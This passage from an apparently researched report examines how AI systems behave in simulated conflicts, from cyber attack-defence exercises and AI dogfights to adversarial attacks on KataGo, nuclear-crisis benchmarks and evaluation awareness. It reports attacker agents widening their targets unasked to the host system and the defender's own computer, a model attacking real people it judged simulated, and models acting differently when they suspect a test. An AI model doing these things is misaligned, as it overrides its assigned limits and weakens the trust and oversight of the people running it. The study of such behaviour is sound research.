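| Network | Captured with no defender | Captured with Opus 4.6 defending |
|---|---|---|
| 6 computers, one guarded | 6 flags of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 6 computers, all guarded | 6 flags of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 computers, one guarded | 20 flags of 30 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| 30 computers, all guarded | 20 flags of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| A company's network | 11 computers of 13 | 6 of 13 |
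| Two linked organisations | 16 computers | 0 |

The reported upper limit of 55% leaves out the weakest defences. An attacker that faced one guarded computer still captured 60–70% of the flags. The 55% appears to come from the company network, where the attacker took 6 computers instead of 11.

The defending copy received a full description of the network and its passwords, while the attacking copy had to discover everything for itself. In the last two exercises the defender also had a 30-minute head start, but each side still won one.

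In the company network, the defender changed the main passwords and blocked more than 6,000 login attempts, but it left the monitoring system unsecured. This single oversight decided the result, because the attacker used that system to recover the new passwords. The defence still slowed the attacker, which needed about 12 hours instead of 4 and took fewer computers.

In the other exercise, the defender noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. This success is slightly less impressive than it looks, because the exercise ended after 7 hours. Without a defender, the attacker had needed about 48 hours of work to take 16 computers, and it took only three in its first session, which lasted about 4 hours.

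Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues repeated the exercise on that network with a much weaker defender, alias2-mini, a small model that put its protective rules on the wrong machine and watched the wrong part of the network. The attacker again captured nothing, mainly because the network was already well protected. In the company network, where the defender's choices mattered more, alias2-mini locked itself out after four hours and the attacker took 11 computers.

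Two models could differ greatly in attack and still defend about equally well. In one set of attack tests, alias2-mini captured none of the 164 flags, while Opus 4.6 captured 67. Yet alias2-mini defended the 6- and 30-computer networks almost exactly as well as Opus 4.6. A government that compared only their attacks would have badly underestimated alias2-mini's defence.

### Tactics that suit the scoring

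Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues explain that the defenders of the 30-computer network blocked so much traffic that nobody could reach the servers. This counted as a perfect defence because only captured flags affected the result. The Cyber Grand Challenge and CAIBench would have penalised it, since both scored whether the software still worked. A real company might prefer a partial intrusion to a network that its own staff can't use.

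DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020 were an even clearer example. Eight teams built AI pilots for simulated one-on-one gunfights between F-16s. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) reports the kills in the last three matches between AI pilots.

| Match | Kills |
|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin against PhysicsAI | 13–2 |
| Heron Systems against Aurora | 17–2 |
| Heron Systems against Lockheed Martin (final) | 16–4 |

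None of these pairs was evenly matched, even though the teams were the top four of eight. DeMay and colleagues attribute Heron's success largely to aggressive and very accurate attacks from the front.

The scoring rules help to explain why this worked. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes them from the Lockheed Martin team's point of view.

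1. A pilot damages its opponent whenever the opponent is 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone in front of the pilot's nose. It does not have to fire.
2. The damage per second is (3,000 − distance) / 2,500. It is therefore five times as high at 500 feet as at 2,500 feet.
3. A pilot loses if its health reaches zero or if it flies below 1,000 feet.
4. If both aircraft survive for 300 seconds, the fight is a draw.

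These rules reward a pilot for pointing its nose at the enemy from close range, whatever the direction of approach. Lockheed Martin's system could switch between three styles of flying. One tried to get behind the opponent, as human pilots usually do. The team rewarded the other two for aiming from any direction, and both learned to attack head-on.

A head-on attack is dangerous in real life because the aircraft may collide. Heron's pilot sometimes passed within 100 feet of its opponent, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020), whereas human pilots in training must stay at least 500 feet apart. Heron would have lost at most a point for a crash in the simulator.

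The simulator also gave each AI pilot its enemy's exact position, speed and health, with no sensor errors, which DeMay and colleagues call unrealistic. Less precise information would probably make it harder to aim during a brief head-on pass.

Tiny differences could still reverse the result of a fight. Pope and colleagues found that the outputs of identical software differed by about one millionth between graphics chips. The software controlled the aircraft 50 times per simulated second, so the differences accumulated and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team solved the problem by cutting off the last decimal places. In a real fight, gusts of wind and sensor errors would cause much larger disturbances.

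DARPA's programme later moved to full-size aircraft, including the X-62A, the modified F-16 described earlier. Its flights tested whether the software could fly safely outside a simulator but did not pit two matched AI pilots against each other.

### Does a win carry over to other opponents?

Heron's AI pilot easily beat Lockheed Martin's in the final, although each beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0. Two systems can therefore get the same score against a third opponent without being evenly matched.

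Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Digital Red Queen* using Core War, a 1984 programming game. Two or more small programs, called warriors, run in the same computer memory, and a warrior wins by making the others crash so that it is the last one running. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write warriors and repeatedly alter them, keeping the versions that fought best.

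They first developed a separate warrior against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the new warriors beat or tied with 96% of the human ones. But each new warrior beat or tied with only 28% of them on average, because it was adapted to the one opponent it was developed against.

Kumar and colleagues then made the process continuous. Each new warrior had to fight all its predecessors together, so the range of opponents grew every round. They ran this process 96 times and tested the results on 317 human-written warriors that played no part in training. On average, later warriors did better against these opponents. One of the strongest beat 80% of them.

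Training each warrior against up to ten predecessors, instead of only the latest one, also made non-transitive cycles of three warriors, as in rock-paper-scissors, 77% less common. Some cycles remained, so a single ranking could still mislead.

Small changes to a warrior's code could completely change the result of a battle, but the warrior's overall quality was more predictable. From the code alone, a simple statistical model explained 46% of the variation in how many human-written warriors a warrior could beat or tie.

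### Why these contests are poor evidence about escalation

In a real crisis, two governments can both gain by not fighting, but this was mostly not possible in the contests. Suppose only two systems, A and B, had played the Cyber Grand Challenge, and each had a working attack on a program that neither had repaired. The scoring formula gives these payoffs, with A's first.

| | B holds back | B attacks |
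|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 200, 200 | 100, 400 |
| **A attacks** | 400, 100 | 200, 200 |

A and B each do better by attacking, whatever the other does. If both attack, they score the same as they would have in peace. Attacking under these rules doesn't show what a system would do if a war could ruin both sides.

Kumar and colleagues scored Core War as a fully zero-sum game. At each moment, the surviving warriors share a fixed number of points. Two warriors that left each other alone would get half each, and if one destroyed the other, it would only take the loser's share. In AlphaDogfight, a pilot that flew away could hope for a draw but had no incentive to seek one. None of the contests let a system negotiate, accept a smaller loss or warn its opponent before using more force.

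The systems' persistence is also hard to interpret. After the defender of the two organisations shut the attacker out, the attacker spent about six more hours looking for another way in, until the researchers ended the exercise. The attacker's instructions set objectives and offered no credit for giving up, which may explain why it kept trying.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues observed one form of escalation, an increase in scope. While they were developing the exercises, attackers that could not reach their assigned targets attacked the system that hosted the exercise, its management network and the defender's own computer. One attacker found passwords in the defender's private instructions and used them to get past all of its defences.

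The researchers responded by listing forbidden targets in the attacker's instructions and running the two sides on separate computers. The attackers had widened their targets without being asked, but the researchers do not report how often, so the size of the risk is unknown. In a conflict between states, the same behaviour could bring a hospital or a neutral country's network into the fight.

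## How can a system be tested against many different opponents?

A government can rarely test its AI system against the rival's actual system, so it has to use substitutes. A single substitute can be badly misleading. Suppose three systems, A, B and C, have competed against each other many times, with these win rates.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 80% | 20% | 50% |
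| **B** | 20% | – | 80% | 50% |
| **C** | 80% | 20% | – | 50% |

The three systems form a non-transitive circle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Each averages 50%, so their Elo ratings would be equal and would predict an even contest between any two of them, although no two have matched strength. If A's owner tested it only against B, the owner would expect to win four contests in five, but A would lose four in five if the rival fielded C.

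Playing a system against a copy of itself is a poor substitute for testing it against different opponents. If both copies start from equal positions, each can expect to win half the time, however good or bad the system is. The game can show how far the copies escalate against each other, but not how the system would act against a different opponent. In Payne's crisis game, for example, GPT-5.2 kept the peace with its copy but lost to other models when there was no deadline.

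### Where do such circles occur?

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that many games are shaped like a spinning top. The top's height represents general skill, and its width at each height represents how many circles exist among strategies of that skill, where each strategy in a circle beats the next, as in rock-paper-scissors. They proved that a wide class of games has this shape and checked it on nine real games. They concluded that developers need a population of strategies to train a strong player, because a player trained against only a few may get stuck in one part of a circle.

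*JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar pattern in more than 10,000 games of xiangqi (Chinese chess) from an online platform. Circles were most common among players in the middle of the rating range.

The owner of a very strong system still has reason to worry about circles, because the top of the shape is not always narrow. Researchers found a large circle that included one of the strongest Go programs in the world when they built strategies designed to beat a particular opponent. Records of ordinary play contain few such strategies, so they can miss circles like this one.

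### How weak play beat a superhuman program

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play and is far better than any human.

1. The researchers froze a copy of KataGo and had a new program, the attacker, play against it repeatedly. The attacker learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it.
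2. While choosing a move, the attacker could run KataGo's neural network to predict the reply. It could not look inside the network.
3. The attacker began against early, weak versions of KataGo. Once it was winning often enough, the researchers gave it a stronger version or let KataGo look further ahead.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead.

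Wang and colleagues then blocked this trick with a rule against early passing and trained a second attacker. This attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

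Both attackers beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but they play Go badly and amateurs can beat them. Human experts have also learned the ring trick and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

A system's exploitability is how much it loses to the opponent best suited to beat it. In the example with three systems, A's worst opponent is C, against which it scores 20%, or 30 percentage points below an even score. By the same measure, KataGo's exploitability was at least 47 points. Nobody can calculate the exact figure, because Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. An attacker's results therefore give only a minimum, since a better attacker may exist.

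### Did the defences work?

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already made the first by adding hand-made examples of the ring to the program's training. Tseng and colleagues made the other two: nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a program built on a transformer, a different kind of neural network.

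| Defence | Original attacker's wins | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made examples | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few percent at most | 90% |
| Transformer network | 2.5% | 78% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the programs looked ahead by different amounts in these tests, but the contrast between the columns is clear. Anyone who tested the defended programs only against the original attacker would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

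After nine rounds, the final program beat every attacker from the earlier rounds, and it was harder to attack when it looked further ahead. One new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the program's computing power, won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Another attacker, which took longer to train, still won 42% of games when the program examined 65,536 positions per move.

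The attackers in the nine rounds may have been too similar. Each one started from the previous one, and all used some version of the ring. To a human the versions look almost the same and are about equally easy to stop, but the program had to learn each one separately.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play helped to cause the weakness. A program that plays only against copies with the same strength and approach has little incentive to explore, so a mistake that both copies make can go unexploited. The researchers inferred this partly by elimination, because changing the type of network had not removed the weakness, but they did not test it directly.

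Later work has reduced the weakness without removing it. In 2025, Ju, Wu and colleagues combined two types of network and cut the attack's estimated success rate from 70% to 24% (*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*). They measured this on 24 games by the original attacker, so the result does not show how their program would do against a new attacker.

In Go Magic's March 2026 interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator says that the program now judges the vast majority of these positions correctly, thanks to more hand-made examples, but that the research problem is "still unsolved". There are too many combinations of rings and surrounding stones to cover them all, but people usually understand the idea after a few examples.

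KataGo has also released its own transformer network. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement by a company that sells Go analysis, reports that the network plays better and misreads complicated fights less often, but it reports no tests against attackers. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues built lost to the ring attack, so stronger average play is not enough reason to think that the new network would resist it.

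The attackers in these studies could practise against the program they meant to beat. A government can deny a rival that access by keeping its system secret, but not if both sides build on a model that anyone can buy. Even a secret system may be vulnerable, because the ring trick worked on several Go programs the attacker had never trained against.

### A procedure for testing

A tester can use the same kind of attack to find weaknesses before a rival does. The whole procedure for testing a system that might take part in a crisis could go as follows.

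1. **Choose what to score.** Wins are not enough. The tester should also record how far each game escalated, which irreversible acts the system took and what both sides lost. Suppose system X wins 60% of its games but sinks a ship in 10% of them, while system Y wins 50% and sinks a ship in 1%. A table of wins alone would favour X.
2. **Assemble varied opponents.** They should differ in aims, skill and temperament. One might want a settlement, another might bluff, and a third might answer every action with a larger one. The tester should include weak and confused opponents too, since the Go attackers were weak players.
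3. **Fill in the payoff table.** Every system plays every other many times, and each cell records the average scores.
4. **Train an exploiter.** This is a new opponent whose only purpose is to do as much damage as possible to the system, or to the current mix of systems.
5. **Add the exploiter and repeat.** The developer improves the system against the enlarged group, and the tester trains another exploiter. The cycle ends when new exploiters gain little.
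6. **Test on held-out opponents.** These are opponents that played no part in the earlier steps. If the system does much worse against them, it has learned to beat particular opponents and not to play well in general.

Steps 3 to 5 follow a method called Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017. A "policy" is a complete way of playing, and an "oracle" is any procedure that finds a good reply to the current opponents. PSRO keeps every policy it has found, works out how often a sensible player would use each one, and trains the next policy against that mix.

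The three systems from the start of this section show why it helps to keep old systems. Suppose a developer begins with A and always trains the best reply to the latest system. The best reply to A is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A, so the developer is back at A after three rounds. Each new system beats the previous one 80% of the time, so the developer could repeat this cycle forever and mistake it for progress.

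PSRO also begins with A and finds C. A sensible player with only these two would always use C, so the next reply is B. With all three in the table, the equilibrium is to use each a third of the time. Nothing in the circle can win more than 50% on average against this mix, so the search stops. That average still includes uneven matchups, since an opponent that always used A would win 80% of its contests with B and 20% with C.

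An equilibrium strategy protects a player from exploitation only in zero-sum games. A crisis is mixed-motive, so the payoff table is more useful for recording which pairings are dangerous than for finding the best strategy.

The tester also has to choose what the exploiters are rewarded for. An opponent trained only to win may never learn to drag both sides into a war, because it would lose too. Some exploiters should therefore be rewarded for provoking an irreversible act, even if they lose as well. Few governments would want that outcome, but a third party might, and a rival could cause it by accident.

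### AlphaStar's league

The best-known large use of this approach was AlphaStar, the program that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built to play the strategy video game StarCraft II. Strategies in StarCraft often beat one another in a circle. For example, an early rush beats a player who invests in the economy but may fail against one who invests in defence.

In 2019 Oriol Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind described training AlphaStar in a league with three kinds of player. The main players trained against themselves and a growing collection of frozen copies of earlier players. They most often faced the opponents they found hardest to beat. The main exploiters trained only to beat the main players, while the league exploiters looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

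An exploiter only had to find a weakness, not play StarCraft well in general. Once it found one, the researchers froze a copy and added it to the league, where the main players had to learn to beat it. They then usually reset the exploiter to its starting point so that it would look for a new weakness. The attackers in the nine Go rounds were never reset, which may help explain why they kept using the ring.

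AlphaStar reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players. That is strong evidence that a league can produce a very good player, but KataGo was also very good on average and still had the ring weakness. Tseng and colleagues suggest using PSRO to find weaknesses like this and train them away, but they did not try it.

### What happened with unseen opponents?

Two studies from 2026 applied these ideas to language models. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, used a game of capture the flag between two teams of three boats. The language models wrote and repeatedly rewrote the programs that controlled the boats, starting from four human-written programs.

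Li and colleagues' method, FAMOU, adds each new champion to the opponents that later programs must beat, and doubles the weight of whichever opponent is hardest for the champion. They compared it with two existing methods, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, which kept the same opponents throughout. After 400 rounds of rewriting, each program played 20 games against each of five opponents used in its development and five new ones.

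| Method | Win rate, five familiar opponents | Win rate, five unseen opponents |
|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | 78% | 34% |
| FAMOU | 74% | 62% |
| OpenEvolve | 69% | 31% |

The figures are averages over three attempts with the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Against new opponents, FAMOU wins most of its games, while ShinkaEvolve loses almost two in three. Testing only against familiar opponents would have missed this difference, because ShinkaEvolve looks slightly better than FAMOU there.

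The growing pool of opponents was probably not the only reason for FAMOU's advantage. Each method got the same number of rounds, but FAMOU used extra computing power to run longer tests. When Li and colleagues removed one feature at a time, using a different language model, removing the longer tests hurt performance the most. They tried each version only once, so the ranking of the features could be due to chance.

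Short tests were nearly useless for ranking the programs. Scores from three games against each opponent had a correlation of only 0.11 with scores from 20 to 40 games, where 1 would mean an identical ranking and 0 no relation. Luck has a large effect over three games, since a program with a 50% chance of winning each game will win all three one time in eight.

The ranking was also not fully transitive, since OpenEvolve's programs beat ShinkaEvolve's head-to-head despite doing worse against the ten test opponents. All five unseen opponents were handwritten programs that were new to the systems under test, but none was an exploiter trained to beat those systems.

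Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness*, had language models play directly, as bidders in auctions and as firms deciding how much to produce. Each model followed written advice that another model regularly tried to improve. When every player's advice changes at once, it is unclear whether a player did better because of its new advice or because its rivals got worse.

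To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues save earlier versions of all the players. They replay the same situation against the same saved rivals with the old advice and with the new, and adopt the new advice only if it earns clearly more. In the auctions, a search for better bids could gain only about a fifth as much against these players as against players that revised their advice without this check. The improvement was smaller in the production game, where the players finished 0.065 from equilibrium, compared with 0.077 without the check.

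Neither study measured escalation, and neither game had an outcome like a war that both sides lose. The studies support using the procedure to avoid misjudging a system's strength, but it is still unknown whether it would work as well for judging a system's restraint.

### What does a clean record prove?

Suppose a system plays 300 games against varied opponents and never takes an irreversible action. If the games are independent and the chance of such an action is p per game, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1%. A higher rate would make a clean record even less likely, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

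A handy approximation for this limit is 3 divided by the number of games.

| Games without a bad outcome | The rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A limit of 1% may not be reassuring, because a system with a true rate of 1% would have a 63% chance of at least one irreversible act in 100 crises. To rule out a rate of one in 100,000, the tester would need about 300,000 games without an irreversible act. Software can play that many games, which people could not, but long games between large language models would make the test expensive.

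The limit also applies to the average over all the opponents in the test. If the 300 games were spread evenly over ten opponents, the system played each one only 30 times. Against any one of them, the tester could rule out only a rate above about 10%.

Repeated games may not be independent. If a system always makes the same choice in the same situation, playing one scenario 300 times gives no more information than playing it once. Ten scenarios with 30 nearly identical games each might give little more information than ten games, and finding no escalation in ten games is compatible with an escalation rate of up to 26%. A tester therefore learns more from varying the scenario and the opponent than from repeating the same pairing.

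The largest gap is between the opponents in the test and those the system will meet. The calculation assumes that both come from the same source, and that the system behaves the same way in a test as in use. KataGo could have played 300 test games against professional players without losing. Those games would have given a fair estimate of its results against professionals, but would not have predicted its results against Wang and colleagues' attacker.

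### Why search for the worst case as well?

Random sampling works for dangers that arise by chance, but a rival can look for a weakness and then use it every time. If one in 1,000 possible opponents can exploit a system, a tester who draws 300 opponents at random has a 74% chance of drawing no exploiters. A rival that finds an exploiter will send it to every encounter, raising its frequency from 0.1% to 100%.

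The tester therefore has to search deliberately for the worst opponent. The system's owner has some advantages in this search because it can practise on the system without limit and examine its inner workings, which the Go attackers could not do. But the search takes a lot of computing power. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to stop them.

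A tester can also search for dangerous situations. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) describes a method called MADRID, which he used on a program that plays a football video game.

1. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 areas and keeps a collection of situations sorted by where the ball is.
2. It picks a situation from the collection and changes it slightly.
3. It measures how much worse the program does from there than another player would.
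4. If the gap is larger than the one already recorded for that area, the new situation replaces the old one.

The result is a map of weaknesses across the whole pitch instead of a single worst case. One of these weaknesses involved the offside rule. A similar map for a crisis system might cover variations in the time left, the balance of forces and the reliability of warnings. It would have a good chance of exposing a change like the one GPT-5.2 showed under deadlines.

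A search that finds no weaknesses is little evidence that a system is safe unless the tester also reports how hard they looked. Tseng and colleagues use the attacker's computing power as one measure of a program's robustness. Finding the passing trick took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, while finding the ring attack took up to 14%. A tester who stopped at 1% might have fixed the first weakness and missed the second. A rival can also keep searching after the test ends, and any update to the system may introduce new weaknesses.

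## How far do simulated conflicts predict real ones?

All of these tests use simulated conflicts, so their results apply to a real conflict only if the system would behave similarly there. At the very least, it should behave similarly when someone runs the same simulation twice.

### Does a model give the same answer twice?

Researchers at CSIS, a policy institute in Washington, and the company Scale AI tested this on a large scale in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*.

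1. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 concern escalation in a crisis. The rest concern arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.
2. The researchers put different countries in the role of the state that the model advises, and added sentences to some versions to raise the pressure. This produced 9,514 prompts.
3. Eight language models answered every prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time. That makes 380,560 responses.

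In the escalation scenarios, the model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers did not treat any answer as correct.

| Model | All five answers the same | Nuclear and non-nuclear answers to the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
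| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All eight | 43% | 24% |

Five identical answers is a demanding standard, since a model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would meet it on only about 44% of prompts. The last column is more worrying, because it shows how often a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. If a model chooses a nuclear option 20% of the time on some prompt, a tester who asks once has an 80% chance of missing it. That chance falls to 33% with five runs and about 1% with twenty.

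Consistency does not make a model safe. Gemini was the most consistent model and recommended no escalation more often than any other model (58% of responses), but it also had the highest rate of recommending nuclear use (1.9%).

The share of responses with a nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Nearly all of these were threats. No model recommended nuclear use in 2% or more of its responses, and Claude never did. Payne's much higher figure of 95% is a share of whole games, which averaged about 16 turns with two choices per turn. An action with a 2% chance per choice would occur at least once in almost half of such games, even if neither player reacted to the other.

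### The country, the wording and the language

Any nuclear-armed country can take the leading role in the escalation scenarios. On average, the eight models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea, 20% when advising Pakistan and 10% when advising the United States. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often for North Korea, while Claude chose them more often for France and Pakistan than for North Korea.

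Some of these differences may reflect real policy. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a smaller follow-up sample, a quarter of the responses that advised China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Whatever the cause, two rival governments could get quite different advice from the same model, and researchers can't detect this with games between invented countries.

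The added sentences had a smaller effect. One described a threat to the state's survival, and another raised a nuclear strike as a possible response. When that strike was strategic, the share of nuclear options rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

Rewording a prompt can change a model's advice even when the prompt's meaning stays the same. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models for written advice in a crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. They scored how much any two answers differed, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. Swapping words for synonyms gave an average score of 0.08 and changing the meaning gave 0.37, so they took 0.25 or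 more as a sign of a real difference. All five models gave inconsistent advice by this measure. When the researchers removed the randomness from the models' answers and reworded the prompt instead, the rewording could cause more inconsistency than the randomness had for most models.

Changing the language can have a much larger effect. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a fictional country, Alpha, in the last round of a contest for resources. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and launching them guarantees victory with no retaliation. The prompt does not mention civilians or ethics. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 30 runs of each version.

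| Alpha's position | Prompt in English | Prompt in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97% | 90% |
| Level with its rival | 93% | 17% |
| Winning easily | 40% | 0% |

The two other Claude models also launched less often in Japanese, as did Gemini 3.1 Pro when Alpha was winning easily. The remaining five models launched in most runs in either language, so using Japanese apparently reduces launches only when a model is already less ready to launch in English.

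Touchent tested whether a poor translation caused the difference by keeping the prompt in English and changing only the language Claude Sonnet was told to reason in. When Alpha was winning easily, Claude Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. The Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral costs and the deaths of millions, neither of which was in the prompt.

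Rival governments will often work in different languages, so a tester who uses only English may misjudge a system that its owner runs in another language. The nuclear benchmark has this limitation too, because all its prompts are in English.

### Can a model tell that the war is not real?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

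Other models can recognise tests too. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests or real use. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test record as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. The newest model in each commercial family was the best at this.

A model that recognises a test might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake. *SayDo* (2026), a study of language models that control simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when it suspected a test and in 39% when it did not. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study with the opposite result. Six models were 10 to 37 percentage points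 less likely to respect warnings in a test than in comparable real programming work.

In OpenAI's research, a model's guess about the purpose of a test affected its success rate more than recognising that it was being tested. A model succeeded 61% of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions.

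In a simulated war, a model could therefore hold back because it thinks the researchers are testing its restraint, or attack because it thinks they are testing its strategic skill. The prompt often indicates what they are testing. Touchent, for example, told the model that it was in an academic simulation and that its leaders expected it to win. He presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

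The 96% figure does not show that suspicion changed Mythos 5.2's behavior, or that a simulated war would overstate or understate its aggression. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of several openly available models. For Mythos 5.2, however, Anthropic's audit linked awareness of a test to a real choice in 43% of transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company says little about whether those choices became better or worse.

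Aggression in a simulation is still worth taking seriously when the model knew that the war was not real, because a model can also mistake reality for a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the cybersecurity test it was taking. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A system that made the same error in a real crisis might fight as it would in a simulation. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model suspects a simulation.

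### Invented rules and a secret opponent

Nobody dies in a simulation, and the designer decides what counts as success. Three of the studies tested GPT-5.2 under different rules, and comparing them shows how much the design can matter.

| Study | Situation | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| The nuclear benchmark | A single question with five options | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of responses |
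| Payne's game against its own copy | 40 turns, no deadline | Never used nuclear weapons |
| Touchent's game | Last round, no retaliation possible | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs |

Each rate describes how the model behaves under one set of rules. A real crisis would have different rules, so none of these rates is the model's true rate of nuclear use.

A fixed menu also leaves out much of what governments do in a crisis, such as consulting allies, sending private messages or asking for more information. When "None of the above" was added to a sample of the benchmark's prompts, models chose it in 19% of responses about escalation and in 14 of 24 about arms control, always proposing conditional cooperation in the latter. For 28 of the 40 alternatives the models proposed, at least one of two reviewers judged the closest listed option to be the model's usual answer. The menu therefore distorted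 the results somewhat but did not create them.

The opponent is harder to reproduce. Even if a government knows which model its rival uses, the rival's system also includes secret instructions, documents and tools. A single line of instructions can make a large difference. In Touchent's game, when Alpha was winning easily, Claude Sonnet launched in 40% of runs with the ordinary English prompt and in 93% with an added instruction to reason in English, although it was already answering in English. A rival could add such a line after a test without knowing its effect.

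The rival may also switch to a new model. The tester could then repeat the old simulation, but OpenAI warns that a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next. If the results change, the new model may be more cautious, or it may only be better at recognizing the test.

### How do human wargames compare?

Armed forces have long used wargames with human players to study crises, and these share some of the same weaknesses. In early 2023, CSIS ran a randomised wargame with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. They advised Green State, a nuclear power whose ally was in a dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State. One group received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities that put the two sides in balance. The other group knew that Purple used AI, but not how much or for what.

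The players did not know that Purple's moves were fixed in advance and would escalate whatever they did.

1. In the first round, Purple was in a crisis with Green's ally. Players chose three responses from a menu of 24, which covered diplomacy, information, military action and economic pressure.
2. In the second, Purple struck two of the ally's bases and killed four of Green's advisers. Players chose a military response and which part of Purple's military network to target.
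3. In the third, Purple attacked widely with conventional weapons, including strikes on Green's warning radars, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

The two groups followed similar strategies and did not differ significantly in their choice of targets or their estimates of nuclear risk. In the third round, however, players who did not know the extent of Purple's AI chose a stronger conventional response, arguing that a decisive blow would prevent a larger war. Players who knew that the two sides were balanced chose more limited strikes, partly to leave Purple a way out.

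A CSIS experiment suggests that not knowing a rival's AI capabilities could be more dangerous than knowing that they match one's own. But it had only 29 players. If they were split about evenly between the two groups, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference, such as a response that 25% of one group chose and 75% of the other, and would usually miss a difference between 25% and 50%. CSIS also reports at least six comparisons between the groups. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 26%. CSIS calls for more observations and a wider range of players.

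Human players bring experience that a language model may imitate badly, but they too know that nobody will die. Adding computers does not necessarily make a wargame more realistic. Shrivastava and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Emery, which found that computer-assisted wargames led to more rational play but also more nuclear use.

Purple's fixed moves made the groups easy to compare but also prevented the players from calming the crisis. The game could therefore show how people respond to escalation, but not how often two sides that react to each other would escalate.

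### What can a simulation establish?

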